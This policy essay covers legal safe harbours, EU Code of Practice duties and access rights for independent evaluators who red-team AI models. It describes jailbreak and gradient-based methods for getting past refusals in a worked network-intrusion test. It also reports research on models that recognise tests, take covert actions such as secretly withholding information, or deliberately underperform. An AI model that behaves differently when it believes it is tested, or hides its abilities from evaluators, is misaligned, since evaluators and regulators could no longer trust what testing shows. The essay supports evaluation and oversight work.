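| Retrains the model in a way that weakens its refusals | Unlikely | Harmless retraining can weaken them by accident, so they are unlikely to count as an access control |
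| Hacks the login system | Possibly | A password check is a standard example of an access control |

The refusal therefore helped testers in one respect. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* points out that a researcher threatened under section 1201 can now cite the Register's analysis in reply. Harley Geiger, a co-author, had argued for the exemption on behalf of the Hacking Policy Council, so he had some reason to see the outcome favorably. But his reading fits the Register's text, and he acknowledges gaps. For example, breaking encryption to study something other than security probably still violates the law.

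An exemption would have given researchers firmer protection than the Register's reasoning, which applies to the evidence she had. A court could see a later case differently. She also left open whether an AI model is a copyrightable work, and whether someone who uses it through a website ever "accesses" it in the legal sense. She added that her finding on opening new accounts was "not an approval of this conduct". A speaker for the opponents had told her hearing that the Copyright Office "can't immunize researchers from terms of service violations and contract liability". Her own view was roughly the same, that the obstacle was the companies' control of their platforms, which no copyright exemption could remove. She suggested that Congress might want to act, and invited researchers to return at the next three-yearly review, due in 2027, if they had evidence that section 1201 was holding them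 back.

### The safe-harbour proposal

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked developers for two separate promises. The Register quoted them to show that legal protection alone would not be enough.

Under the legal promise, the company agrees not to sue or threaten to sue anyone who does good-faith research within its published rules. It treats the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes no claim under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and waives any terms of service that would forbid the work. If someone else sues the researcher, the company says publicly that the research was in good faith.

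In the technical promise, which covers account bans, the company commits to making all reasonable efforts not to penalise the accounts of good-faith researchers. It also commits to not restricting research for being against its interests, and to running an access programme in which independent reviewers assess proposals promptly. If it suspends an account by mistake, the researcher must be able to appeal through a transparent process and get the account back.

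A tester needs both the legal and the technical promise. Suppose a researcher wants to measure how often a chatbot will write a scam email aimed at pensioners. If the company makes only the legal promise, it can't sue her but can close her account before she finishes. If it makes only the technical promise, she keeps her account but may still get a lawyer's letter when she publishes.

In return, researchers accept duties that security testers already know. They test only the systems the company has put in scope. They report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for as long as publishing them would break the law. They must not disrupt the service, destroy data or invade users' privacy. If a flaw exposes other people's data, they stop testing, report the flaw at once and delete their copies of the data.

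The proposal differed from what companies offered in early 2024 mainly in its scope. Several developers already had safe harbours, but these covered conventional security problems such as account break-ins. Longpre and colleagues wanted protection for research into any output that a company's usage policy forbids, including hate speech and misinformation. They also objected that Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith. That discretion makes the promise hard to rely on, because a company could deny protection to a researcher whose findings embarrass it.

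A company can waive only its own claims. Knowingly generating certain images is a crime in some places, whatever the purpose, and a developer's permission doesn't make it legal. Longpre and colleagues therefore wanted governments to give clear guidance on testing for illegal content. They thought guaranteed protection from prosecution might require a statute, though a policy like the Justice Department's could also help.

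### What companies and the Justice Department did next

OpenAI acted first, extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the proposal. Longpre and colleagues found the boundaries still unclear.

Other policies still focused on security. IBM (2025) protects people who look in good faith for "a security flaw or vulnerability". That wording may not cover someone who shows a serious fault of another kind, such as a recruitment assistant ranking women below equally qualified men. Anthropic's disclosure policy, as described in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, covers testing for the "sole purpose" of identifying a vulnerability that can be reported. Anthropic also expects testers to do only what is "minimally required" to prove that it exists. This limit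 suits model evaluation badly, because a tester who wants to know whether a jailbreak works 2% or 60% of the time has to keep using it after the first success, whereas one successful entry is enough to prove that a server has a hole. Anthropic does say that it supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing.

In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug-bounty programmes, offered its customers a standard text for AI research. A customer that adopts it recognises good-faith AI testing as authorised, promises not to sue the researchers, grants them limited exemptions from its terms of service and supports them if third parties bring claims. This is close to the legal half of Longpre and colleagues' proposal. HackerOne's text covers only systems the adopting company owns or controls. HackerOne named several customers in its announcement, including Anthropic,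 but did not say which had adopted the text.

HackerOne's older safe harbour for security research also handles disputes over good faith better than a "sole discretion" clause does. Under *Safe Harbor*, both sides should look to common practice among security researchers if they disagree. No independent party decides the dispute, but others can see that a company is in the wrong if it ignores accepted practice.

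The US government had moved less by then. After the copyright ruling, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy wrote that the Justice Department was exploring protection under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for people who disclose AI flaws. Early in 2026, HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the department's 2022 charging policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". She described HackerOne's text as groundwork that industry had to lay without further guidance from the department. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) reported that, as of June 2024, members of Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but not yet AI safety research.

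### The Code of Practice's rule against retaliation

Europe has gone further. Measure 3.5 of the Code of Practice, printed in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits signatories not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. That one sentence covers both lawsuits and account bans. It protects evaluators as long as they meet five conditions:

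1. They don't intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless they have express permission.
2. They don't intentionally access, change or use sensitive or confidential user data in violation of EU law. If they do come across such data, they collect only what is necessary, don't spread it, and delete it as soon as the law allows.
3. They don't deliberately use their access in ways that put public safety and security at significant risk.
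4. They don't use their findings to threaten the developer, its users or anyone else in the supply chain. Disclosure under a policy and timetable agreed in advance doesn't count as a threat.
5. They follow the developer's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

An evaluator who crashes a service by accident keeps the protection, because the Code excludes only intentional disruption. The public safety condition is more open to dispute. Asking a model for instructions to make a pathogen is a normal safety test, but a developer could call it a dangerous activity, especially if the model provides them.

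The developer writes the disclosure procedure and could use it to bury a finding. To limit this, the Code requires the procedure to say that the developer can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days, about six weeks, after it learns of the findings. That is less than half of the 90 days that Longpre and colleagues describe as usual. It is also better for evaluators than the OpenAI contract excerpt that requires written approval before publication and lists no grounds for refusing it.

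The developer can take longer if this is "exceptionally necessary", for example because disclosure would materially increase the systemic risk. Suppose an evaluator finds a short phrase that makes a model give working instructions for a biological weapon. Publishing the phrase before the developer has fixed the problem would be reckless, so some exception is needed. But the Code doesn't say who decides that a delay is necessary, or limit how long it can last. The exception is also most likely to apply to the most alarming findings. An evaluator might avoid the delay by disclosing that the attack works but withholding the phrase, though a developer could argue that disclosing even that would show attackers where to look.

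The rule applies only to companies that have signed the safety chapter, so as of August 2026 it didn't cover Meta. The evaluator must also be independent, which the Code defines as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaching conclusions free from its control. A small nonprofit that gets much of its budget from a developer's testing fees might not qualify.

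It's also unclear whether the rule protects someone who tests the public product without being selected by the developer. The sentence on retaliation refers to "the independent external evaluators" and follows a promise of free access for evaluators whom the developer selects, so it could be read as protecting only them. It could also reasonably be read more widely, because the Code's definition of independence applies to any person or organisation, and signatories agree to interpret the text in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. Punishing a competent outsider for finding a danger would defeat that purpose. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, an unselected tester would be unwise to depend on the rule.

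The Code also does not change contract law or computer-misuse law. A signatory that sued an evaluator would break its commitment and weaken its claim to comply with the AI Act. The evaluator could complain to the Commission's AI Office, but might have to defend the lawsuit in the meantime.

### Could bad actors pose as researchers?

Someone who wants malware and someone testing whether a model will write it may send identical prompts. If companies promise not to sue or ban researchers, criminals have a reason to pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues accept that the difficult part of the technical promise is telling the two apart without burdening the developer too much.

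Where lawsuits are concerned, Longpre and colleagues have a good answer to the objection that a safe harbour would help malicious users. Protection depends on what a person did, and a court can examine that afterwards. Someone who sold malware or never reported the flaw would fail the conditions and could be sued as before. They take this argument from a 2022 proposal for research on social media, according to which a safe harbour built this way would enable no more malicious use than having none. The argument is convincing, because a criminal gains little from a promise that lapses once anyone examines his conduct.

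It works less well for account bans, because the harm may be done before anyone reviews the case. Longpre and colleagues propose two options for developers. Universities or nonprofits could vet researchers in advance, give them traceable credentials and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role in research on Meta's user data. Alternatively, a developer could keep suspending accounts that look suspicious, as long as it explains its decisions, hears appeals and reinstates genuine researchers.

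Vetting is safer, but it brings back some of the favouritism that the safe harbour was supposed to end, because a company could accept only a few partner institutions and leave out its critics, as Longpre and colleagues concede. Appeals leave testing open to more people, though a tester might wait weeks to get an account back. The better choice probably depends on the subject. Someone studying bias or plagiarism can do little damage while a review is pending, so appeals should be enough. For biological weapons or cyberattacks, one wrong guess about a user's motives could do great harm, and today's models are much more capable than the early 2024 models Longpre and colleagues had in mind, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Advance vetting seems worth its drawbacks for those subjects.

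Longpre and colleagues also argue that bans discourage honest researchers from looking for weaknesses, while criminals go on exploiting them. This argument is strong for attacks that are already circulating. It is weaker for an attack that nobody has found yet, because a researcher who discovers and publishes it may teach it to criminals. The period of confidentiality before publication is meant to reduce that risk.

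### What a safe harbour doesn't supply

A safe harbour removes a penalty for testing, but it does not require anyone to provide the means to test. In terms of Hohfeld's shrimp salad example, the owners have promised not to punish the guest for eating, but they can still withhold the dish.

The academic researchers in the copyright proceeding listed several ways in which a company can obstruct a study without punishing anyone. It can change or withdraw a model during a test. It can stop showing the probabilities that a model gives to possible words, refuse to sell more usage, or decline to reveal which model produces the answers. A company may do any of these for ordinary commercial reasons, so a researcher would struggle to prove retaliation.

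The gap matters most for tests of dangerous capabilities, which need a helpful-only version of the model, preferably with its reasoning traces (the text it writes while working towards an answer) and enough compute to run the test many times. A promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts does not require the developer to provide any of these. Measure 3.5 requires free access for some evaluators, but that duty is separate from the promise not to retaliate.

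Longpre and colleagues call the technical safe harbour a precondition for earlier, deeper or subsidised access. They also found that much outside testing had concentrated on Meta's Llama models, partly because researchers could download the weights and experiment on their own machines, where no company could close their account. But researchers prefer to test products that millions of people use, because faults in those do the most immediate harm, and many of those products run on closed models.

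## Duties to inform evaluators of their access rights

Lawmakers who impose a duty to inform have to decide whom the developer must tell about an access route, when and in how much detail, and what counts as compliance. If they leave these points vague, a developer can meet the duty while informing almost no evaluators.

European data protection law settled most of these points years ago. It also separates the duty to inform people of a right from the duty to help them use it.

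### Informing and facilitating in data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over the personal data that organisations hold about them, such as the right to see the data and to have mistakes corrected. The CNPD's *CHAPTER III*, a copy of the relevant articles from Luxembourg's data protection authority, sets out what the organisation responsible for the data, called the controller, must tell people. For example, when a patient fills in a form at a private clinic, Article 13 requires the clinic to identify itself, explain why it wants the data and how long it will keep them, and tell her that she has these rights and can complain to a supervisory authority. If the clinic gets her data from someone else, Article 14 gives it up to a month to tell her this, or less if it contacts her or passes the data on sooner.

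The Article 29 Working Party, an EU advisory body on data protection, explained how much a controller must do to inform people in its *Guidelines on transparency under Regulation 2016/679* (2017). To "provide" information, a controller must give it to people or point them straight to it, so that they don't have to search for it among terms and conditions. In an app, it should never be more than "two taps away". An average member of the intended audience should be able to understand it, and a controller that isn't sure can test the wording on a panel of users. The working party thought it unfair to tell people to keep checking a notice for changes. The controller should contact them directly about important changes and give them time to react.

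Article 12(2) also requires the controller to "facilitate the exercise" of these rights, which the working party lists separately from informing people about them. Its example is a health service that offers online and paper request forms, accepts letters and emails, and has a contact who helps people by phone or email. The controller must respond within a month, or within three if the requests are complex or numerous, so a clinic that informs patients of their rights but ignores their requests still breaks the law. The controller can't normally charge for responding. If it refuses a request, it must explain why and tell the person that they can complain to the authority or go to court.

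Even the duty to facilitate requires fairly little in the patient's case. Recital 59 of the regulation, in the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy, describes it as providing ways to request access and, if applicable, obtain it free of charge. Facilitating an evaluator's request would require much more of a developer, because the evaluator wants weeks of computing time and the attention of engineers, whereas the patient wants a copy of a file that the clinic already has.

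### Three notice duties in the Code of Practice

Developers that have signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice accept three duties that involve giving notice. The table compares them with Article 13.

| Provision | Whom to tell | When | What to tell them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 13 | The person whose data the controller collects | When it collects the data | Her rights, the use of the data, where to complain |
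| Code, Measure 3.5 | Anyone, by publication | No date | Criteria for choosing evaluators of models on the market |
| Code, Measure 9.1 | Companies that build on the model, users, other third parties | No date | Where to report a serious incident |
| Code, Appendix 3.5 | Evaluators the developer has identified; the public, if it issues a call | "Promptly", after an "early" search | Not specified |

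Measure 3.5 requires the developer of a model already on the market to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, that version's reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. A model is exempt if it is no riskier than one that has already passed an assessment. The developer must publish "suitable criteria for assessing applications" from evaluators. The criteria may differ between versions, so a developer could admit any competent university team to the public version and require background checks for the version with the fewest safeguards.

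Under the European Commission's text, a developer can comply with this part of the measure just by publishing the criteria. It doesn't have to announce how many places it has or when it will decide, or tell a laboratory why its application to test a frontier model was rejected. By contrast, a patient who asks for her medical file gets a deadline for the clinic's response and, if the clinic refuses, an explanation.

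Applying also does not oblige the developer to accept the laboratory, so the laboratory has no power in Hohfeld's sense. The developer can reject an applicant who meets every criterion on the ground that it already has enough evaluators. Its duty is to give access to enough evaluators, and no particular evaluator can easily claim to be one of them.

Measure 9.1 covers serious incidents involving a model, such as a death or a major cybersecurity breach. It requires the developer to "facilitate" reports from outsiders "by informing" them of direct reporting channels, "if available". A clear web page with a reporting address is therefore enough to meet this duty. A developer with no channel seems to have nothing to announce, although the Code asks it to consider setting one up.

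Information may well be enough to get incidents reported. For example, a hospital that has seen a model contribute to a patient's death already has the facts and only needs to know where to send them. If the developer learns from the hospital's report that its model was involved in a death, it must make an initial report to the AI Office within ten days. For a serious cybersecurity breach, the deadline is five days.

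Measure 3.5 uses "facilitate" very differently. There, the developer facilitates monitoring by giving evaluators access to actual models. The word therefore guarantees an evaluator very little in a statute or contract unless the drafter lists what the developer must supply.

### The public-call exception

Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk before release. Every developer's list of systemic risks includes these four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A developer may therefore need several evaluators, and finding one for cyberattacks doesn't excuse it from looking for one in biology.

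There are two exceptions to the requirement for outside tests. The first covers models no riskier than one that has already passed an assessment, which a new flagship model will rarely be. The second, under Appendix 3.5, covers a developer that looked for evaluators and gave notice in good time but failed to appoint any. Such a developer may go ahead if it judges the risk acceptable. In data protection law, by contrast, telling a patient about her rights never releases the clinic from handing over her file.

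A developer that needs an outside evaluator for biological weapons has to start searching early. The European Commission's text gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example, so other kinds of search may also qualify. It doesn't define "early", but its other figures suggest a minimum. The call takes four weeks, and the Code treats at least 20 business days of testing as appropriate for most risks, which adds another four. With time for vetting and contracts, the developer probably needs to begin about ten weeks before release. A call opened only four weeks before release would last long enough, but it could not reasonably count as early because it would close just as the model went on sale.

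The developer must also promptly notify the evaluators it has identified. The Appendix doesn't specify what the notice should contain. A useful notice would have to include the dates, the version offered and the risk to be studied, because a small biology group may have to postpone other work to take part. The 10 to 14 days' notice that Dave Kasten described to NPR would hardly be prompt if the developer had known its release date for months.

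The developer must also have failed to appoint anyone adequately qualified. Evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and proper information security, and they must agree to keep any commercial secrets they need to see. The developer is the first to judge whether they meet these requirements, and it could interpret them so strictly that nobody qualifies.

The terms a developer offers also matter. Suppose three good groups answer the call, but all decline because the developer offers them only five days and no helpful-only version of the model. Read literally, the exception covers this developer, since it searched, gave notice and appointed nobody. But signatories promise evaluators adequate access, time and other resources in the same Appendix, and they also agree to read the Code in light of its purpose. The better reading seems to be that an offer no competent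 evaluator could accept shouldn't count as a search, though the text doesn't settle the point.

Summaries of the exception can make it sound looser than it is. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) says it applies when developers cannot secure evaluators "after reasonable efforts", but omits the conditions that developers search early and give prompt notice. Those two conditions would exclude a developer who tried hard but too late.

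A developer that qualifies for the exception must still account for the extra uncertainty of having no outside evaluation when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Suppose its own testers find that the model helps novices complete 30% of a dangerous laboratory procedure, and the developer has set its limit at 50%. The Code already requires a safety margin, partly because testers may fail to bring out everything a model can do. With a margin of 10 percentage points, the developer treats the result as 40%, and the model passes. Since no outsider has checked the result, the developer should widen the margin. The model still passes with a margin of 15 points, but a margin of 25 raises the result to 55%, and the model fails. The developer would then have to restrict or hold back the model, add safeguards and assess it again.

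The Code doesn't specify how much wider the margin should be. A developer that trusts its own testers can decide that the lack of outside tests adds hardly any uncertainty and leave the margin almost unchanged. This is a serious weakness, because outside evaluators are there partly to correct misplaced trust in the developer's own testers.

The developer must also justify its use of the exception in its model report to the AI Office. The report is normally due by the day of release, but if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send an interim version first and the rest within 15 business days. The interim version must disclose whether outside evaluators informed the decision to go ahead, but it can leave out the account of the failed search. The AI Office may therefore be unable to judge the search until three weeks after release. The public may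 never see the account, because the published summary need only describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards at a high level.

An evaluator who thinks a call was a sham could write to the AI Office. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers, which include requests for information and model recalls, apply from 2 August 2026.

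### What experiments show about information and help

Economists have compared information with practical help in settings outside AI. In *Take-Up and Targeting*, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019) randomly divided about 30,000 people in Pennsylvania into three equal groups. All were aged 60 or over and probably qualified for SNAP, the American food-assistance programme, but weren't enrolled.

| Group | What people received | Enrolled after nine months | Cost per extra person enrolled |
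|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing new | 6% | – |
| Information only | A letter and a reminder postcard, with the state's phone number | 11% | About $20 |
| Information and help | Almost the same letter and postcard, with the number of a nonprofit that helped callers apply | 18% | About $60 |

The nonprofit's staff estimated each caller's benefit, filled in and submitted the application, and helped collect the documents. About 30% of people in each of the two letter groups phoned, so the different results probably came from the help itself rather than the prospect of it. Roughly 75% of applications succeeded in each of the three groups. Help therefore led more people to apply but didn't make an application more likely to succeed.

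Information and help together raised enrollment by 12 percentage points. Information accounted for 5 of those points and was much cheaper. On these rounded figures, each additional person enrolled through the help cost around $90. Leaving out the reminder postcard cut the effect of the information by about a fifth.

Information was less effective in a student aid experiment run with the tax-preparation firm H&R Block and described in *The Role of Simplification and Information in College Decisions* (Bettinger, Long and colleagues, 2009). One group got information about federal aid and help with the form, another got only the information, and a control group got neither. People who got help were substantially more likely to submit the form and to start college the following autumn. Information alone had no significant effect on how many people submitted the form.

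*The Role of Application Assistance and Information in College Decisions*, from the research centre J-PAL, reports that help cost about $88 per participant. Among students who were still their parents' dependants, this came to $1,100 for each additional student enrolled, which implies that help got about 8 more in every 100 into college. For independent students the cost per additional student was $5,833, which implies only 1 or 2 more in every 100.

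Help worked better than information in both experiments, but the experiments are an imperfect guide to what evaluators need. Many of the pensioners seem to have underestimated what they would gain from applying, and a letter could correct that. METR and SecureBio already know that a helpful-only version would be useful but lack the means to get it, so notice would probably do less for them than it did for the pensioners.

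The help in these experiments also went only as far as getting people through an application, after which the government paid the benefit. An evaluator whose application succeeds may still lose the connection or run out of computing budget in the first week. Neither experiment measured what happens when people win a right but don't receive what it entitles them to, so both may understate how much practical support matters to evaluators.

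A university virology laboratory that has never dealt with a developer is more like the pensioners, because it may not know that companies give outsiders access to unreleased models, or may assume that they would never choose a laboratory of its kind. A public call could help such groups a lot, and the developer would need little more than a web page and someone to read the replies.

A call might still reach the wrong people. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo found that people who enrolled because of the letters were less poor and less ill than usual enrollees, and that those who never phoned looked needier than those who did. By analogy, a call on a developer's website might mostly attract well-funded groups that already follow the company's announcements. This would matter less than it does for food assistance, because a group with staff and secure computers is often the better evaluator. But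 the call could miss specialists in languages or regions that the large organisations don't cover. To reach them, a developer would have to send the call to universities and national institutes, just as a controller under the GDPR has to bring information to people instead of waiting for them to find it.

Notice also makes refusals visible. A group that a developer never considered has nothing to show a journalist or a regulator. Once the developer has published its criteria, a rejected group can compare its own record with them and publish the result. If the criteria require three years' work in biosecurity and the developer rejects a team with ten, people will want to know why. People can also criticise the criteria, for instance if they favour organisations that have worked for the developer before.

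This pressure depends on rejected applicants being willing to speak publicly, and those who hope to be accepted for the next model have a reason to keep quiet. The Code could borrow from Article 12 of the GDPR and require developers to give every applicant a reasoned answer within a month, with a copy to the AI Office. The AI Office could then see when a developer keeps rejecting qualified people, even if none of them complains publicly.

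## Duties to facilitate testing

An evaluator who answers a developer's call and is selected still needs access to a model and the means to test it. Appendix 3.4 of the Code of Practice lists what a developer must give the people who evaluate its models before release. Appendix 3.5 extends the list to independent evaluators, so in principle they can use the same resources as the developer's own testers.

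As with the Code's other promises, evaluators can't enforce the list themselves. If a developer promises an engineer's help and the engineer never answers messages, the evaluators can only complain to the AI Office.

### What the developer must supply

The table pairs each item in the European Commission's text with the mistake it guards against.

| What the developer supplies | What can go wrong without it |
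|---|---|
| The version with the fewest safeguards | The evaluator mistakes a refusal for an inability |
| Reasoning traces | The evaluator can't see why an attempt failed, or that the model had recognised the test |
| Activations, gradients and logits, as appropriate | The evaluator misses abilities or tendencies that don't show in the answers |
| The system prompt, relevant training data, test sets and past results | The evaluator mistakes a rule in the model's instructions for a limit on its skill, or a memorised answer for real skill |
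| Time, with at least 20 business days for most tests | The evaluator reuses old tests and reports the first failure as final |
| Compute | Long tasks stop halfway, and a few lucky or unlucky runs decide the result |
| Engineering support | A crashed tool counts as a failure by the model |
| No storing or analysis of test runs without the evaluator's permission | The developer learns the questions and prepares the next model for them |

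Logits are the raw scores a model gives to each possible next token. Gradients show how a small change in the model or its input would change the output. A tester can use gradients to search for an input that gets past a refusal, instead of guessing.

Most of the mistakes in the table make a model look weaker or safer than it is. Information about training data also helps evaluators avoid overestimating what a model can do. If the training data included a hacking exercise and its solution, the model may repeat the solution without being able to break into anything new, and an evaluator who uses that exercise will overestimate the model's hacking ability.

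The entry on engineering support covers inspecting the results for software bugs or refusals that cause a model's abilities to be underestimated. Suppose a model succeeds in 40 of 100 attempts, and the logs show that the simulated network crashed in 25 of the 60 failures. Excluding those 25 attempts, the fair success rate is 40 out of 75, or 53%.

The rule against storing and analysing test runs protects later tests as well as the current one. A developer that kept an evaluator's questions could train its next model on them, and the evaluator would then be measuring that model's memory. But the rule also makes it harder to notice a tester misusing a model that lacks safeguards, so a developer may ask to keep logs as a condition of access.

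Measure 3.5 requires free access after release, which the developer can provide online, on its own premises, on hardware it supplies, or by publishing the weights. The measure covers only the models and their reasoning traces. The rest of the list applies to the full assessment that a developer carries out before release and after some major changes. An evaluator who gets free access six months after release may therefore get no past test results and no help from an engineer.

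The data rule is also looser after release. The developer may store and analyse the results, but only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and it can't train on the test runs without permission. This lets the developer learn about dangers, but it can also spoil the tests. If an evaluator finds 200 jailbreak prompts that work, the developer could filter out those prompts without fixing the underlying weakness, and they would all fail in the next round of testing.

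### Can't or won't: a worked example

Suppose a university security group wants to know whether a new model can break into a company's network and copy the customer database without human help. It builds a simulated network, gives the model ordinary hacking tools, and counts a run as a success if the model copies the database. The figures that follow are invented.

**Under a duty to inform**, the developer tells the group when the model will come out, that a helpful-only version exists and how to apply for it. The group applies, and the developer turns it down. After release, the group opens an ordinary account and makes 50 attempts. The model refuses 47 times and tries but fails the other 3 times. Even if the model could succeed in one attempt out of five, it would fail all three about half the time, because 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is 0.51. The group has learned that the model usually refuses plain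 requests, but almost nothing about its skill. Because of the notice, the group can at least report that a better test was possible and that it didn't get to run it. The developer may also close the account, since 50 requests to break into a network look like an attack.

**Under non-retaliation alone**, the group can keep its account and start using jailbreaks. It pays for 400 more attempts, and in 20 of them the model tries the task and fails. A model that could succeed one time in five would fail 20 fair trials in a row only about 1% of the time, but these weren't fair trials. A filter may have cut some runs off, the jailbreak text may have distracted the model, and a usage limit may have ended runs that needed another hour. The result shows that this group couldn't get the public version to do the task, but not that an attacker with better jailbreaks would fail too. A single success would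 have been much more informative, because it would have shown both that the model has the skill and that someone can get past its safeguards.

Under a duty to facilitate, the group gets the helpful-only version of the model with the filters off, 20 business days, compute for several hundred long runs, and an engineer. The model fails all of the first 100 runs. According to the logs, a tool crashed in 30 of them. The reasoning traces show that in 10 others, the model stopped after writing that the network looked like a test. The engineer repairs the tool. The group makes the network more realistic, retrains the model on some solved exercises, and runs 300 new attempts, all of which fail. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be only about 5%, so the rate in this setting is probably below 1%.

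This negative result is much more useful than the other two, but it has limits. An attacker with unlimited retries might succeed even if each try had only a 1% chance, since 300 tries would give a 95% chance of at least one success. The group would need more compute to rule out lower success rates. A real network may also differ from the simulated one in ways that help the model. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results are informative about other settings.

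The model might also have been holding back without writing anything about it. Evaluators can do little to check for this without access to the model's internals.

### Evidence on depth of access

Charnock and colleagues worked out what each kind of access adds to an evaluation by reviewing published evaluation reports, existing standards and research on open-weight models, and by talking to experts. They ran no experiments. Their main concern is false negatives, where a test misses a dangerous ability that a model has. Reading the model's raw reasoning helps an evaluator tell whether it is refusing a task or is unable to do it, and retraining the model can reveal abilities that safety training has hidden.

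*The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, gives more direct evidence about models that recognise tests. It describes an experiment Apollo ran with OpenAI, in which researchers edited the o3 model's reasoning as it worked. When they removed passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test, its rate of covert actions, such as secretly withholding information, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages in a second comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator with ordinary black-box access would have recorded the 13.2% rate but could not have made the edit that raised it.

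In its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic found signs of test recognition in the activations 6.5% of the time, but in the written reasoning only 0.8% of the time. Another Anthropic method, which translates activations into plain language, found such signs 16% of the time when the model had written nothing of the kind. These figures are hard to compare, and none reliably estimates how often models recognise tests, but they suggest that an evaluator who sees only the written reasoning will miss many of the cases.

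Apollo concludes that outside evaluators should get whatever access the developer's own testers used, unless the developer shows they don't need it. Apollo tests models for developers and would benefit from this rule, but the figures don't depend on its opinion. However, they measure how a model behaves, not how skilled it is. For the university group's question, the helpful-only version and the chance to retrain it probably matter more than activations.

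Goyal and colleagues report the most systematic measurements, though they didn't test any dangerous capability. In two of their three experiments, they measured how well a probe could tell honest responses from dishonest ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers and used probes of 4 to 100 queries to estimate how differently each classifier treated two groups. Larger probes cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the unequal treatment is a difference between average outputs, which an evaluator can observe from outside the system.

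The experiment on swapped responses involved training 1,500 classifiers. A probe given only the final predictions scored about 0.5, however many queries it made. Access to the model's raw score raised the probe's result by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer added another 0.06, and the first hidden layer, nearest the input, added another 0.05.

The lie-detection experiment used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Without access to the models' hidden layers, probes trained on 3,000 transcripts scored 0.90 on average. With access to one hidden layer, they scored 0.92 after training on 100 transcripts and 0.98 after training on 3,000. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. Full access raised the score by 0.21 for a Mistral model, whose lies were hard to spot from the text, but by only 0.08 for one of Google's Gemma models.

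These scores fell sharply when the researchers tested the probes on kinds of lies that weren't in the training data. With full access and all the data, the average dropped from 0.99 to 0.67, and for some of the new lies deeper access made the probes worse. In one of the new kinds, which is close to the university group's concern, a model denies knowing an answer because the user has stated a harmful purpose. Some of the paper's charts also show the best of 64 runs, which makes the probes look more accurate than they usually are.

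Access to a model's helpful-only version and reasoning traces seems the safest requirement to write into law. The case for requiring access to activations is fairly strong when evaluators want to know whether a model recognises a test, but weaker when they want to detect unfamiliar kinds of lies.

### What "adequate" and "appropriate" leave open

Appendix 3.4 provides for "adequate" access to the model "including, as appropriate", its activations and other internals. The Code's glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum, which would suggest that access to the internals is compulsory, but "as appropriate" largely removes that requirement.

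The glossary defines "appropriate" but not "adequate". "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Best practice means whatever developers accept as working best. If they all came to accept that outsiders need only a query connection, a developer could argue that providing one was best practice.

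Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, similarly argues that the AI Office has to enforce definitions that depend partly on developers' own criteria. Developers decide what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy of such choices, which would make them visible without telling developers how to choose. This would help the AI Office compare developers, but it would not set a minimum standard.

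The Code gives some support for a minimum level of access. Under one recital, appropriate measures will "often" require at least the state of the art. Appendix 3.4 is more useful because it ties adequate access to the tests that Appendix 3 requires. In those tests, testers must use state-of-the-art techniques to reduce the risk of underestimating a model or being deceived by it, and must be at least as good at drawing out its abilities as the criminals they are worried about. If criminals can jailbreak or retrain a model, an evaluator who can do neither doesn't have adequate access. This seems a better argument for evaluators than the word "adequate" alone.

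What counts as the state of the art is still open to disagreement. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues described full access to activations as beyond it. In May Apollo argued that it should include access to activations for tests of loss of control, and that developers should provide this access by default when there are reasonable grounds to suspect that a model is recognising tests or deliberately underperforming. Apollo suggested that official guidelines could settle the matter. The AI Office has held a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence (European Commission, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*) and has asked experts for their views on embedded evaluation (European Commission, *Call for participants*).

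The Code gives the 20 business days only as an example of what is appropriate for "most" risks and methods, so a developer that offers five can claim that its case is an exception. That might be true of a standard test that the evaluator has run many times, but hardly of a new one that someone still has to write and debug. The developer must be able to give the AI Office its reasons on request, but the evaluator has no right to see them, and the model may be on sale by the time the AI Office asks.

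Developers that haven't signed the Code can rely on even vaguer language. The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models* notes that the AI Act's preamble refers to adversarial testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". A non-signatory such as Meta could argue that internal testing satisfies the Act.

### The exemption for similar models

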